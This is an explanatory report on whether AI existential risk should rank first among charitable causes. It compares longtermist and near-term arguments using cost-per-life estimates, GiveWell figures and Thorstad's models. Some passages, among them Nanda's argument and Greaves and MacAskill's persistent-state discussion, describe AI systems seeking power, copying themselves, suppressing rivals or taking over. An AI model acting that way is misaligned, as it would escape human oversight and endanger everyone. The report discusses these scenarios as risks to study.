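# Long-termism, near-termism and the ranking of AI risk among charitable causes

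## What the dispute is about and how the sums are done

Effective altruism is a movement of donors and researchers who compare whole causes to find out where money and work do the most good. They mostly compare global health in poor countries, the welfare of farmed animals, and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them rank existential risk first, and within it the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control. The standard argument for that ranking relies on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Humanity could last for millions of years, and extinction would prevent nearly all the lives still to come, so even a slight cut in the chance of extinction outweighs a great deal of good done today. Others in the movement think the ranking can be justified without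 longtermism, because an AI catastrophe could come soon enough to kill people alive now.

### The exchange of 2022

The argument took its present shape in 2022, when the philosopher William MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe The Future*, his book arguing for longtermism. That April, Scott Alexander (2022) complained in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the word "long-termism" added little. He pointed out that AI, pandemics and nuclear war are dangers of the coming decades that might kill his readers and everyone they know, so people can worry about them without first settling the moral standing of people in the year 30,000. He allowed that longtermists have more reason to fund some projects, such as a tiny rise in economic growth that compounds over centuries or a slow improvement in a civilisation's values. But he rarely saw them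 work on such things unless there was a nearer-term benefit as well, and he thought that someone planning carefully for the next hundred years would mostly choose the same projects as a longtermist.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, replied on the Forum in August. In his rough estimates, which gave no weight to future people, reducing AI risk was still the cheapest option per life saved, but only narrowly ahead of animal welfare. He concluded that *strongly* prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people.

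Alexander replied nine days later on Astral Codex Ten, near the end of *Book Review* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book. He noted that Lifland's own near-term figures put AI risk first and that only animal welfare came close, a cause many people dismiss because they do not care about animals. He thought a donor could get close to a sensible spread of giving by using two other ideas, marginal thinking (the next dollar to a cause usually does less than the first) and moral parliaments (in which rival moral views share out a budget). For any remaining gap, he relied on common-sense principles like "it would be extra bad if humanity went extinct".

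Alexander and Lifland disagree less than this suggests. Both use the same numbers, but Alexander takes the ranking directly from them, while Lifland asks whether it would survive a correction to the underlying guesses. A narrow lead built on rough guesses would not reliably survive one. If extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, as Alexander's last principle holds, then something besides the living must also count, whether that is the unborn or humanity's continuation. This is a far weaker commitment than a philosophical longtermist makes, and most people probably share it, but a donor who relies on it is no longer using a purely near-term ranking.

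Alexander added that MacAskill had to be on Lifland's side, since otherwise there would have been little point in writing the book. MacAskill had already given his view in a comment under Alexander's April post. He wrote that near-termists and longtermists might agree on what is best to do, though he personally doubted it. He thought any agreement was fragile because new evidence or more funding for existential-risk work could end it. He also said that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years.

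### Who counts

MacAskill's comment also separates two views that often share a name. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is *a* key moral priority, while strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority, so that effects on the far future usually determine which option is best. He prefers to promote the weaker claim, partly because he is more confident of it and partly because he thinks the two views currently support the same actions most of the time.

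In this report, near-termism means ranking causes by their effects on people and animals living now or within a few generations. Some writers use the word differently. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, for instance, equates "strong neartermism" with strict exponential discounting, which reduces the value of a benefit by the same fraction for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a life saved a century from now would count for about a twentieth of a life saved today. A near-termist in this report's sense need not discount anything, because she counts only those who live within the next few generations and treats them all alike.

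Where she draws it matters a good deal, and people who call themselves near-termists draw it in at least three places.

The narrowest standard counts only people alive now, so extinction today would count as the loss of about eight billion lives, with nothing added for the births it would prevent. The loss is smaller the later the catastrophe comes, because more of these people will have died of other causes and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. An AI catastrophe in 2035 would therefore count as far worse than one in 2090.

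A wider standard also counts the next few generations, roughly the children and grandchildren of people now living. This multiplies the human stake in preventing extinction by a small number, but it still excludes the trillions of future people on whom the longtermist argument relies.

The third standard adds animals, both those alive now and those that will exist soon. Farmed chickens live from about six weeks to two years, so a campaign that gets hens out of cages mostly helps birds that have not hatched when the donor gives. Counting only animals alive at that moment would leave out nearly all of the benefit. The same problem affects global health to a lesser degree, since a bed net hung next year will protect some babies not yet conceived. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same boundary for every cause. Someone who counts next year's hens when assessing a cage-free campaign should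 also count next year's people when assessing extinction.

### Worth funding, or worth funding first

Much of the argument about AI risk and longtermism conflates whether the work is worth funding with whether it is the best use of the money. The first question is fairly easy to answer. If there is a serious chance that AI will kill everybody within a few decades, and spending can lower that chance by any noticeable amount, then somebody should fund the work. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued along these lines in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, writing that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". MacAskill's remark about the next twenty years makes a similar point.

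Ranking is harder, because AI risk has to be compared with the best charities anyone has found. In *antimonyanthony's shortform*, the Forum user antimonyanthony thought it plausible that researchers and policy people would together prevent extinction from AI, but had not seen a compelling estimate that the next dollar or hour spent on AI alignment could compete with the best global health charities or with work against factory farming. These views are consistent, because a field can matter enormously as a whole while one more donation to it does very little.

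The same confusion makes it easy to mistake people who decline to put AI first for people who do not care about future generations. In *What We Owe The Future*, her review of MacAskill's book, Piper (2022) reports that people working on cash transfers, clean water or vaccines almost never give her that reason. She writes that effective altruists largely agree that we should try to secure a vast future "if possible", but many hold back because they doubt whether anyone knows how. A donor who counts only the living has to face that doubt as well.

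### The cost of a life, by way of a probability

The arithmetic that puts AI risk and bed nets on one scale is short:

**cost per life saved = *C* ÷ (*N* × Δ*p*)**

*C* is the money spent, *N* is the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and Δ*p* is how much the money lowers the probability of that catastrophe.

If *N* is 8 billion and a programme lowers the probability of extinction by one basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001), then *N* × Δ*p* is 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001, or 800,000 expected lives. GiveWell (2026), the American charity evaluator whose estimates most of these comparisons use, expects the programmes it funded in its 2025 metrics year to save about 86,000 lives, less than a ninth as many.

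The 800,000 lives saved are an expected value. The programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody, and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Multiplying that chance by the number of people it would save treats the gamble as equal in value to saving 800,000 people for certain. Some donors reject that step for reasons that do not depend on any view about future generations.

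"Reducing AI risk by 1%" can mean a relative or an absolute cut. If the starting risk is 10%, a relative cut of 1% lowers it to 9.9%, a difference of ten basis points, or 8 million expected lives. An absolute cut of one percentage point lowers it to 9%, a difference of a hundred basis points, or 80 million expected lives. It is not always clear which one a published estimate uses, and mistaking one for the other changes the cost per life tenfold.

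Setting *N* at 8 billion assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, but the definition of existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive under permanent and terrible conditions. Some work on existential risk, such as building refuges, is meant to help a remnant of humanity recover after most people have died. A longtermist might value this as much as preventing the disaster, while someone counting only present lives would count only the few people who reach the refuge.

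Most of the difficulty, though, is in estimating Δ*p*, because no one can run a trial on extinction. An estimate of how far $100 million would lower the risk depends on someone's judgement about timelines, what researchers could do with the money and whether AI developers would adopt the results. The cost per life saved is inversely proportional to Δ*p*, so if the true reduction is a tenth of the estimate, saving each life costs ten times as much.

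### The yardstick

GiveWell's figure for global health is the price that AI-risk work has to beat. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, which it last updated in September 2025, gives these average costs per life saved:

| Programme | Charity | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination | New Incentives | $4,500 |
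| Bed nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $5,500 |

Saving a life costs far more than a net, which costs about $6, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. For a 2020 grant in Guinea, GiveWell expected $7.2 million to provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, or one life for about every 940 nets.

Donors can use this yardstick to work backwards to a break-even cost for AI-risk work. At $4,500 a life, saving 800,000 people through global health would cost $3.6 billion (the range in the table gives $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion). So if a donor counts only people alive now, and counts them equally, AI-risk work beats GiveWell's charities when it can cut the risk by a basis point for less than roughly $3.6 billion. On a standard that includes animals, it would also have to beat animal welfare work to rank first.

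Lives differ in length, however, and many interventions relieve illness without preventing any deaths. Health economists account for both with the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. A year of illness counts as a fraction of a DALY, depending on its severity. *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, an explainer on an older GiveWell estimate, counts a child's death as about 80 DALYs, or about 30 if later years are discounted at 3% a year. At $4,500 per life saved, that is about $56 or $150 per DALY averted.

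Converting lives into years of life slightly weakens the case for AI risk, because GiveWell's charities mostly save small children, whereas a catastrophe would kill people of every age. If the typical victim is thirty and has 45 years left, saving that person adds a little over half the 80 years added by saving a child. The 3% discount narrows the gap to about 25 years against 30. Eighty years may also be too high an estimate for the child. A contributor to *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life*, a Forum discussion, guessed that someone saved at the age of five has around an even chance of reaching sixty. For a catastrophe in the near future, the adjustment is less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in Δ*p*.

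GiveWell (2021), on a methods page it has kept up to date, also calls its own estimates "often highly uncertain". Its published costs are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. Individual grants can differ considerably. Two malaria-medicine grants from March 2024 cost about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. The cost to a new donor can also differ from the average. GiveWell gives the example of a charity distributing mosquito nets that could save 200 lives with its first $1 million, in the places with the most malaria, and 250 more with the next $2 million. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but anyone who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life.

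In practice, the last dollar a funder spends can do much less good than its average dollar. GiveWell scores grants against a benchmark, combining different benefits with moral weights based on its staff's personal values. In 2025, it generally considered grants that scored at least 8 times the benchmark, while its spending averaged about 16 times. By these scores, a grant that only just qualified did about half as much good per dollar as the average grant.

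The cost of saving a life through global health work is also likely to rise. On 30 November 2026, the funder Coefficient Giving announced another $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, bringing its commitments for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that more funding makes the marginal grant less effective, but expects GiveWell to keep finding more highly cost-effective opportunities than it can fund. A higher cost per life saved makes AI-risk work look better by comparison, unless new money is also raising the cost of reducing risk by a basis point.

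## The case that future generations decide the ranking

When the formula for the cost per life saved counts only people alive now, *N* is eight billion. Longtermists also count everyone who would live later. If there are enough of those people, AI-risk work saves lives far more cheaply than any cause that helps only the living, and a donor no longer needs an accurate estimate of how much risk her money removes.

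### Strong longtermism

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves, is the standard defence of this view. It makes two claims about the most important decisions people face, such as where to give money. The first is that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a century from now. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

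To defend these claims, they compare the most good a donor can do in each period. For the near future they use bed nets, which save one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They set animal welfare aside. They accept that a more speculative project might do better, but they think even a much higher figure would leave their argument largely intact.

They begin their analysis of the far future with the number of people. If humanity lasts a million years, which is within the usual range for a mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, then 10¹⁴ people are still to come. This is their most cautious estimate, and it assumes that humans never settle space and that no computer is ever conscious. Even a small probability of space settlement or conscious computers raises the expected number enormously. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by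 itself. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, with 10¹⁸ as a middle case.

They then need an act whose effects last, since the effects of most acts fade or become impossible to predict. They look for what they call persistent states, conditions the world would stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is one, and humanity's continued existence is another. A world under a superintelligent AI with fixed goals could be a third, because the AI could copy itself and suppress its rivals indefinitely. If an act changes which of these states the world enters, its effects last as long as the state does.

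For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, well below the 1–10% that they take to be expert opinion. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, which lowers the risk by a tenth of a basis point. They make similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids. The table shows how many lives $100 saves, depending on the expected number of future people:

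| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10²⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Even on the cautious estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bed nets. A donor could therefore be badly wrong about the price of saving a life today and still choose correctly. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, concluded that "we can often simply ignore shorter-run effects".

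Under deliberately cautious assumptions, future people decide the ranking, because it reverses if only the living count. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a basis point would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today. If that costs $1 billion, it comes to $12,500 a life, compared with $3,500 to $5,500 for GiveWell's top charities. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous, or that money reduces the danger more easily, might rank AI risk above these charities even without counting future people.

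### If the risk never falls

Multiplying by 10¹⁴ assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will survive the next million years, but it could die out in the next century. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, using a model from Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* that the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is one in six.

In the model, each century of human life is worth *v*, and in each century humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction. A century counts only if humanity gets through it. The chance of getting through the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is:

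***v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r***

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 1% it is worth 99, and at 0.1%, 999.

Suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, or *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

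***fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv***

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk gives the donor more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or at 2%, and removing it altogether is worth one century.

Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may be valuable without being astronomically valuable, but even a small share of a century's value is a great deal of life. With eight billion people alive at any time, a century's value, *v*, is 800 billion years of life. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures, $1 billion lowers this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the risk per century, *r*, is constant at 20%, that gains 0.00001 × *v*/*r*, or 40 million years of life, at $25 each. If only people alive today count, and they have 45 years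 left on average, it gains 3.6 million years at about $280 each. GiveWell's charities gain a year of life for about $56. An expected future of five centuries is therefore enough to put AI safety ahead of bed nets, though by a factor of about two rather than 4,000.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks future generations need perhaps 10 to 100 times the weight of the present one for existential risk to be the top priority. A century at today's population contains a little over twice as many years of life as the present generation has left. The constant-risk model therefore gives future generations about 10 times the present one's weight at a risk of 20% per century, and about 110 times at 2%. A donor can reach Todd's range without assuming that humanity will settle the galaxy, but one who is as pessimistic about the risk as many longtermists reaches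 only the bottom of it.

The constant risk may be lower than the pessimists believe. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Nicholas Stern's figure of a 0.1% extinction risk per year is at least ten times too high. Stern's figure amounts to roughly 10% per century, which makes the future worth about ten centuries, while Ng's would make it worth about a hundred or more.

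Thorstad also tries to restore the larger multiplier by changing the model. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If value doesn't grow but the risk is cut by 10% in every century, the gain is five-ninths of a century. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.2%, the cut is worth nearly 50,000 centuries, but few people who are alarmed about AI believe the risk is that low.

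### Whether the danger will pass

The astronomical multiplier returns if the risk is high now and later becomes very low. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, called the dangerous stage the "time of perils". Suppose it lasts *T* centuries at risk *r*, and that the risk then falls to *s* for good. A cut of *f* in this century's risk is now worth:

***fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*T* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s***

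The first term covers the dangerous period and is always less than *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut when the present risk is 20%:

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of danger | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
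| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the risk never falls, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. The cut is worth far more only if the period of danger is short and the world is very safe afterwards, because humanity is unlikely to survive 20 centuries at 20% risk per century, whatever a donor does today.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser as it grows more powerful. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. He considers greater unity among nations as an example. If a government responsible for 5% of the world's people cared about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. He thinks the hypothesis needs far more than this twentyfold increase in concern.

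Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this spending can drive existential risk towards zero if society allocates its resources optimally. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from technology. Governments also tend to underfund safety, because each pays the full cost of its efforts while the whole world shares the benefit.

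Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, and an AI that had taken over the Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI, that an aligned AI (one that does what people want) could end the danger by managing every other risk. Bernard (2023) examines this argument in *Charting the precipice*, written for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes. He lists 18 premises that the full case for overwhelming value may depend on. Among these are that the aligned AI can control other existential risks, prevent anyone from building a misaligned rival, stay aligned indefinitely and never come under the control of people who would misuse it. The future must also be good, and the people in it must count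 morally.

Bernard uses hypothetical numbers, not his own estimates, to illustrate how the premises' probabilities multiply. If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each is 75% likely, the whole case is 0.56% likely. If each is 50% likely, the whole case is 0.0004% likely. He thinks anyone relying on this case alone must be willing to act on a probability below 1%.

These products probably understate the chance that risk will fall. An AI able to prevent engineered pandemics could probably also stop a rival AI, so the premises tend to be true together, as Bernard acknowledges. Several premises also concern how much the future is worth, not how dangerous it is. Bernard quotes one supporter who thinks civilisation has a better than even chance of reaching lasting safety. A one-half chance only halves the expected value of a safe future, which hardly matters when that value is astronomical.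 Even a 1% chance of the most favourable case in Thorstad's table adds 1.6 centuries to the value of the cut, sixteen times its value under constant risk. A 0.0004% chance would add almost nothing, so the hypothesis must be at least moderately credible unless the safe future is far longer than the table allows.

A donation that makes the future safer is also worth less if its effect does not last. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model to 20 combinations of risk and growth. It finds that the value of reducing risk is finite in all of them, vast only in some, and heavily dependent on how long the reduction lasts. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction* argues that the benefits fade to nothing, as they do for global health work. For AI, how long the benefits last depends on what the money buys. A safety method that developers keep using also protects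 against later systems, while delaying one dangerous system protects people only until someone builds it.

### How many people there will be

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects to other steps in the longtermist calculations. Nick Bostrom had argued that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future people over a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that humanity has even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century averages less than about two in a million. A tiny increase in the chance of surviving a billion years can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

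Thorstad also criticises estimates that treat one danger as if it were the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled $250 billion of biosecurity spending that cuts biological risk by 1%, and with one of their three methods they estimated a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. When Thorstad adds other existential risks, for a total of 20% per century, and limits the effect of the spending to this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The correction is much smaller for AI because, in the constant-risk model, cutting one danger by a fraction *f* gains *fv* multiplied by that danger's share of the total risk. Biological risk is a tiny share of the total in these estimates, while Ord attributes about 10 of his 17 percentage points to AI.

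Thorstad's last objection is that there may be far fewer future people than longtermists assume. For decades, birth rates in most rich countries have been too low to maintain the population, and they are falling elsewhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if births settle at 1.66 per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If each lived 80 years, they would have at most about seven times as many years of life as the present generation has left. That multiple is below Todd's range, even with no existential risk.

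Geruso and Spears also have a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access volume edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad. The volume includes Greaves and MacAskill's argument, several challenges to it, and a chapter in which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give longtermism only a limited role in the case for preventing catastrophes.

Another chapter, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, concludes that it is not in standard population models. They assume that policymakers already divide their spending so that the last dollar does equal good against every risk, by the policymakers' own measure. A longtermist donor should then choose the risk whose long-run harm is greatest relative to the harm policymakers already count. If the population is shrinking anyway, a war or famine might prevent a tenth or a hundredth as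 many future lives as extinction would. Policymakers might count its harm as a similarly small fraction of extinction's, in which case the donor would have no special reason to choose extinction risk.

In May 2025, David Mathers asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether longtermists had a standard reply to Thorstad (Mathers 2025, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*). In the discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that low birth rates will not last indefinitely, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He added that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and that he saw no clear opposition to this. On birth rates, Thorstad has replied that they are falling quickly even in high-fertility groups, and that children often do not share their parents' attitudes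 to family size. Digital minds are harder for him to dismiss, and he leaves them out of his demographic argument.

The economist Philip Trammell replied that Greaves and MacAskill had already answered a related Thorstad paper on how many decisions longtermism applies to. Anyone with a dollar to give can spend it on asteroid detection, which they estimate does more than twice as much good in the long run as a top GiveWell charity does in the short run. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that longtermists mostly fund AI work, whose effects are much harder to predict. Trammell said he was not defending AI-risk reduction, so even a successful reply would not show that AI should rank first. The reply may also fail, because a high risk from AI makes asteroid detection less valuable. Telescopes installed today may have only a few decades of use before AI either destroys humanity or makes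 them obsolete.

Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeros". Longtermists tell him their case can survive conceding a factor of a million here and a factor of a billion there, but he doubts it can survive all the concessions together. That depends on how large the initial estimate is. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate puts AI safety ahead by a factor of 4,000, which one or two concessions could remove. Their main estimate puts it ahead by a factor of about 40 trillion, but relies on small chances of a gigantic future. In an earlier paper, the philosopher Christian Tarsney similarly found that the case for longtermism may need either disputable empirical claims or a willingness to stake everything on minuscule probabilities.

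### Cluelessness

Even with a vast future at stake, donors may be unable to tell which acts improve it, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Its simplest form concerns accidental effects. A trip to the shops can delay a stranger, change which child she later conceives and so alter who is alive centuries from now. Nobody has reason to expect such effects to be good rather than bad, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that they cancel out in expectation.

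The problem is harder when there are reasons on both sides. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. He might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering the value of speeding up science. Donors to AI safety face a similar uncertainty. Longtermists disagree about whether some of the work they fund, such as accelerating supposedly safe AI, makes a catastrophe less likely or more likely, and a vast future multiplies the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success.

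Greaves and MacAskill reply that an expected value already allows for ignorance. The donor only has to think that AI safety work is more likely to help than to backfire, and Greaves and MacAskill consider it too pessimistic to deny this. They grant that the probabilities are partly a matter of judgement but think no reasonable numbers would put bed nets ahead. To put bed nets ahead, they have to assume that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the risk from AI is only 0.001%, and that $1 billion would remove just 0.001% of that risk.

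Some philosophers think that evidence this thin cannot justify any single probability. They represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities and call one option better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Greaves and MacAskill believe AI safety is still the better option, though they are less confident of this than when they use a single estimate. They test the case in which the work does very little good. A reasonable estimate on which it does harm would be a more serious threat to their conclusion, because neither option would then count as better.

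Bed nets also have uncertain long-run effects, because saving children's lives affects population, economic growth and politics for generations. Greaves and MacAskill leave these effects out of their comparison. A near-termist can ignore them because she does not count the far future, but a longtermist who chooses bed nets to avoid uncertainty still has no idea what her donation will do in the long run.

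### Longtermists who would not put extinction first

Someone can care mainly about the far future and still rank preventing extinction below other causes. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the priority of preventing extinction may depend on both whether survival would be good and how good it would be. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* considers the possibility that humans will create more suffering than happiness, in which case their survival could be bad. A person who gives extra weight to preventing suffering will reach that conclusion more easily.

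*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that survival is probably good, because future people are unlikely to want the things we consider bad. But it also predicts that most future harm will occur where indifferent or malicious agents are in control. This gives longtermists concerned with suffering a reason to work on who or what controls the future, even if that work doesn't make humanity's survival more likely.

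AI may still come first on such a view, for a different reason. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI takeover need not leave an empty world, since the AI might create enormous numbers of conscious workers to pursue its goals. Improving their lives would be good even if the future as a whole were bad. It would also be good on many person-affecting views, on which an act is better only if it is better for someone who exists, or will exist whatever we do. On those views, preventing births by going extinct is usually not a loss in itself. The argument depends on the workers being conscious and on safety work today being able to improve how an AI treats them.

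Other longtermists want to shape the values and institutions that humanity carries into the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues against Bostrom's principle that existential risk should be the sole priority for anyone who gives all times equal weight. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or very poor. If many futures lie in between, moving humanity from a mediocre future to a much better one could matter as much as preventing its extinction. Longtermists would then have to compare the two kinds of work by how much each dollar achieves.

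## The case that the danger to people alive today is enough

Many people who work on AI risk do not think they need the argument about future generations. They would want to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes even if humanity had no future beyond this century. In their view, the disagreement that matters is about how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it fairly likely will put AI first, whatever she thinks about people in the distant future.

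Alexander made this case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, citing the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He concluded that AI might kill any reader under about fifty. A later Forum post, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, adds that the probability doesn't have to be very high for AI to be the most likely cause of death for you and your family.

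This is partly an appeal to self-interest. Lifland replied to Alexander in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, and Alexander wrote in the discussion under it that a normal person choosing between saving everyone she loves and giving chickens bigger cages will not decide by counting healthy years of life. A donor who cares more about her family than about strangers does have an extra reason to favour AI work, because AI threatens her family and malaria probably doesn't. But charity rankings normally count all human lives equally, and a donor who does the same can't use that reason.

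### The price of a one-in-a-million chance

Alexander compares preventing an apocalypse with funding global health. If an apocalypse would kill seven billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is worth 7,000 lives. Saving that many people through GiveWell-style charities costs about $30 million, or a little under $4,300 each. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore be willing to pay up to $30 million for that chance, and would need to count future generations to justify it only if it cost more.

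He doubted that anyone faces such a choice in practice. He thought nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small, and that $30 million could probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million. He had to imagine an extreme case to make near-termists and longtermists disagree, a choice between a charity certain to lift a billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so a near-termist is indifferent while a longtermist prefers to prevent the war.

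In a realistic, much smaller version of this choice, a donor with $30 million has to guess whether it would lower the risk from AI by more than one in a million. Alexander's calculation gives her a break-even price of about $3 billion per basis point of risk reduction, but not the actual price, which Greaves and MacAskill put at $10 billion. His remark about small probabilities also counts against his own conclusion, because a donor who can't estimate such small reductions can't tell whether the actual price is above or below the break-even price.

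### A 1% risk within a lifetime

In *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* (2022), Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, reduces the case to two claims. He thinks there is at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in his lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance that a pandemic does. He believes these claims are enough to support most of effective altruism's practical conclusions. His own estimate for AI is 10–20%, but he argues from 1% because the case doesn't need a higher figure.

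Nanda argues that engineers can probably build something more capable than the human brain, because evolution produced human intelligence under severe constraints, such as the energy a brain uses and the width of the birth canal. Such a system might have reason to seek power if it could outperform people at important tasks, make plans to achieve its objectives, and understand what power over people would let it do. Specifying the right objective is notoriously hard, so the system might end up competing with humanity. Nanda considers this argument plausible enough to justify the 1% figure, but not conclusive.

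His moral views differ greatly from those of most longtermists. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, and has some sympathy for person-affecting views. He gives people alive now somewhat more weight than people in the near future, and far more than people in the distant future. He says none of this has important implications for what he does. He would also be content to prevent disasters that kill billions without permanently ending civilisation, which a strict longtermist would consider much less important.

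A 1% risk makes AI a huge problem, but a donor can't tell from that figure how much of the risk her money would remove. One commenter on Nanda's post objected that Nanda also needed a good plan for lowering the risk. The commenter added that many people in AI safety and biosecurity believe careless work makes things worse.

Nanda also conceded that someone could accept his two claims and still reasonably think that global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem. Another commenter thought this undid his conclusion, since longtermism might then be necessary to show that AI is the *most* important cause. Nanda replied that these disputes are usually about facts. He said he often met people who dismissed AI risk, but very rarely anyone who agreed with him about its importance and still ranked another cause first. He acknowledged that his experience might be biased, and that people who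 give animals great weight might be an exception.

### What governments already pay to save a life

Carl Shulman points out that some US agencies will pay up to $4 million to save one citizen. At that rate, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, then reducing it by a hundredth of its size is worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, even if it places no value on foreigners or future generations. Shulman thinks the reduction would cost far less than that, and that the benefits would probably be more than a thousand times the cost.

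Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, develop this into a full cost-benefit analysis, using much more cautious figures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years they use Ord's estimates of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe. A constant risk of about 1.85% per decade adds up to the same total:

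**1 − (1 − 0.0185)¹⁰ ≈ 17%**

The world's population will stay below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed five billion people before then would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. An American alive today therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

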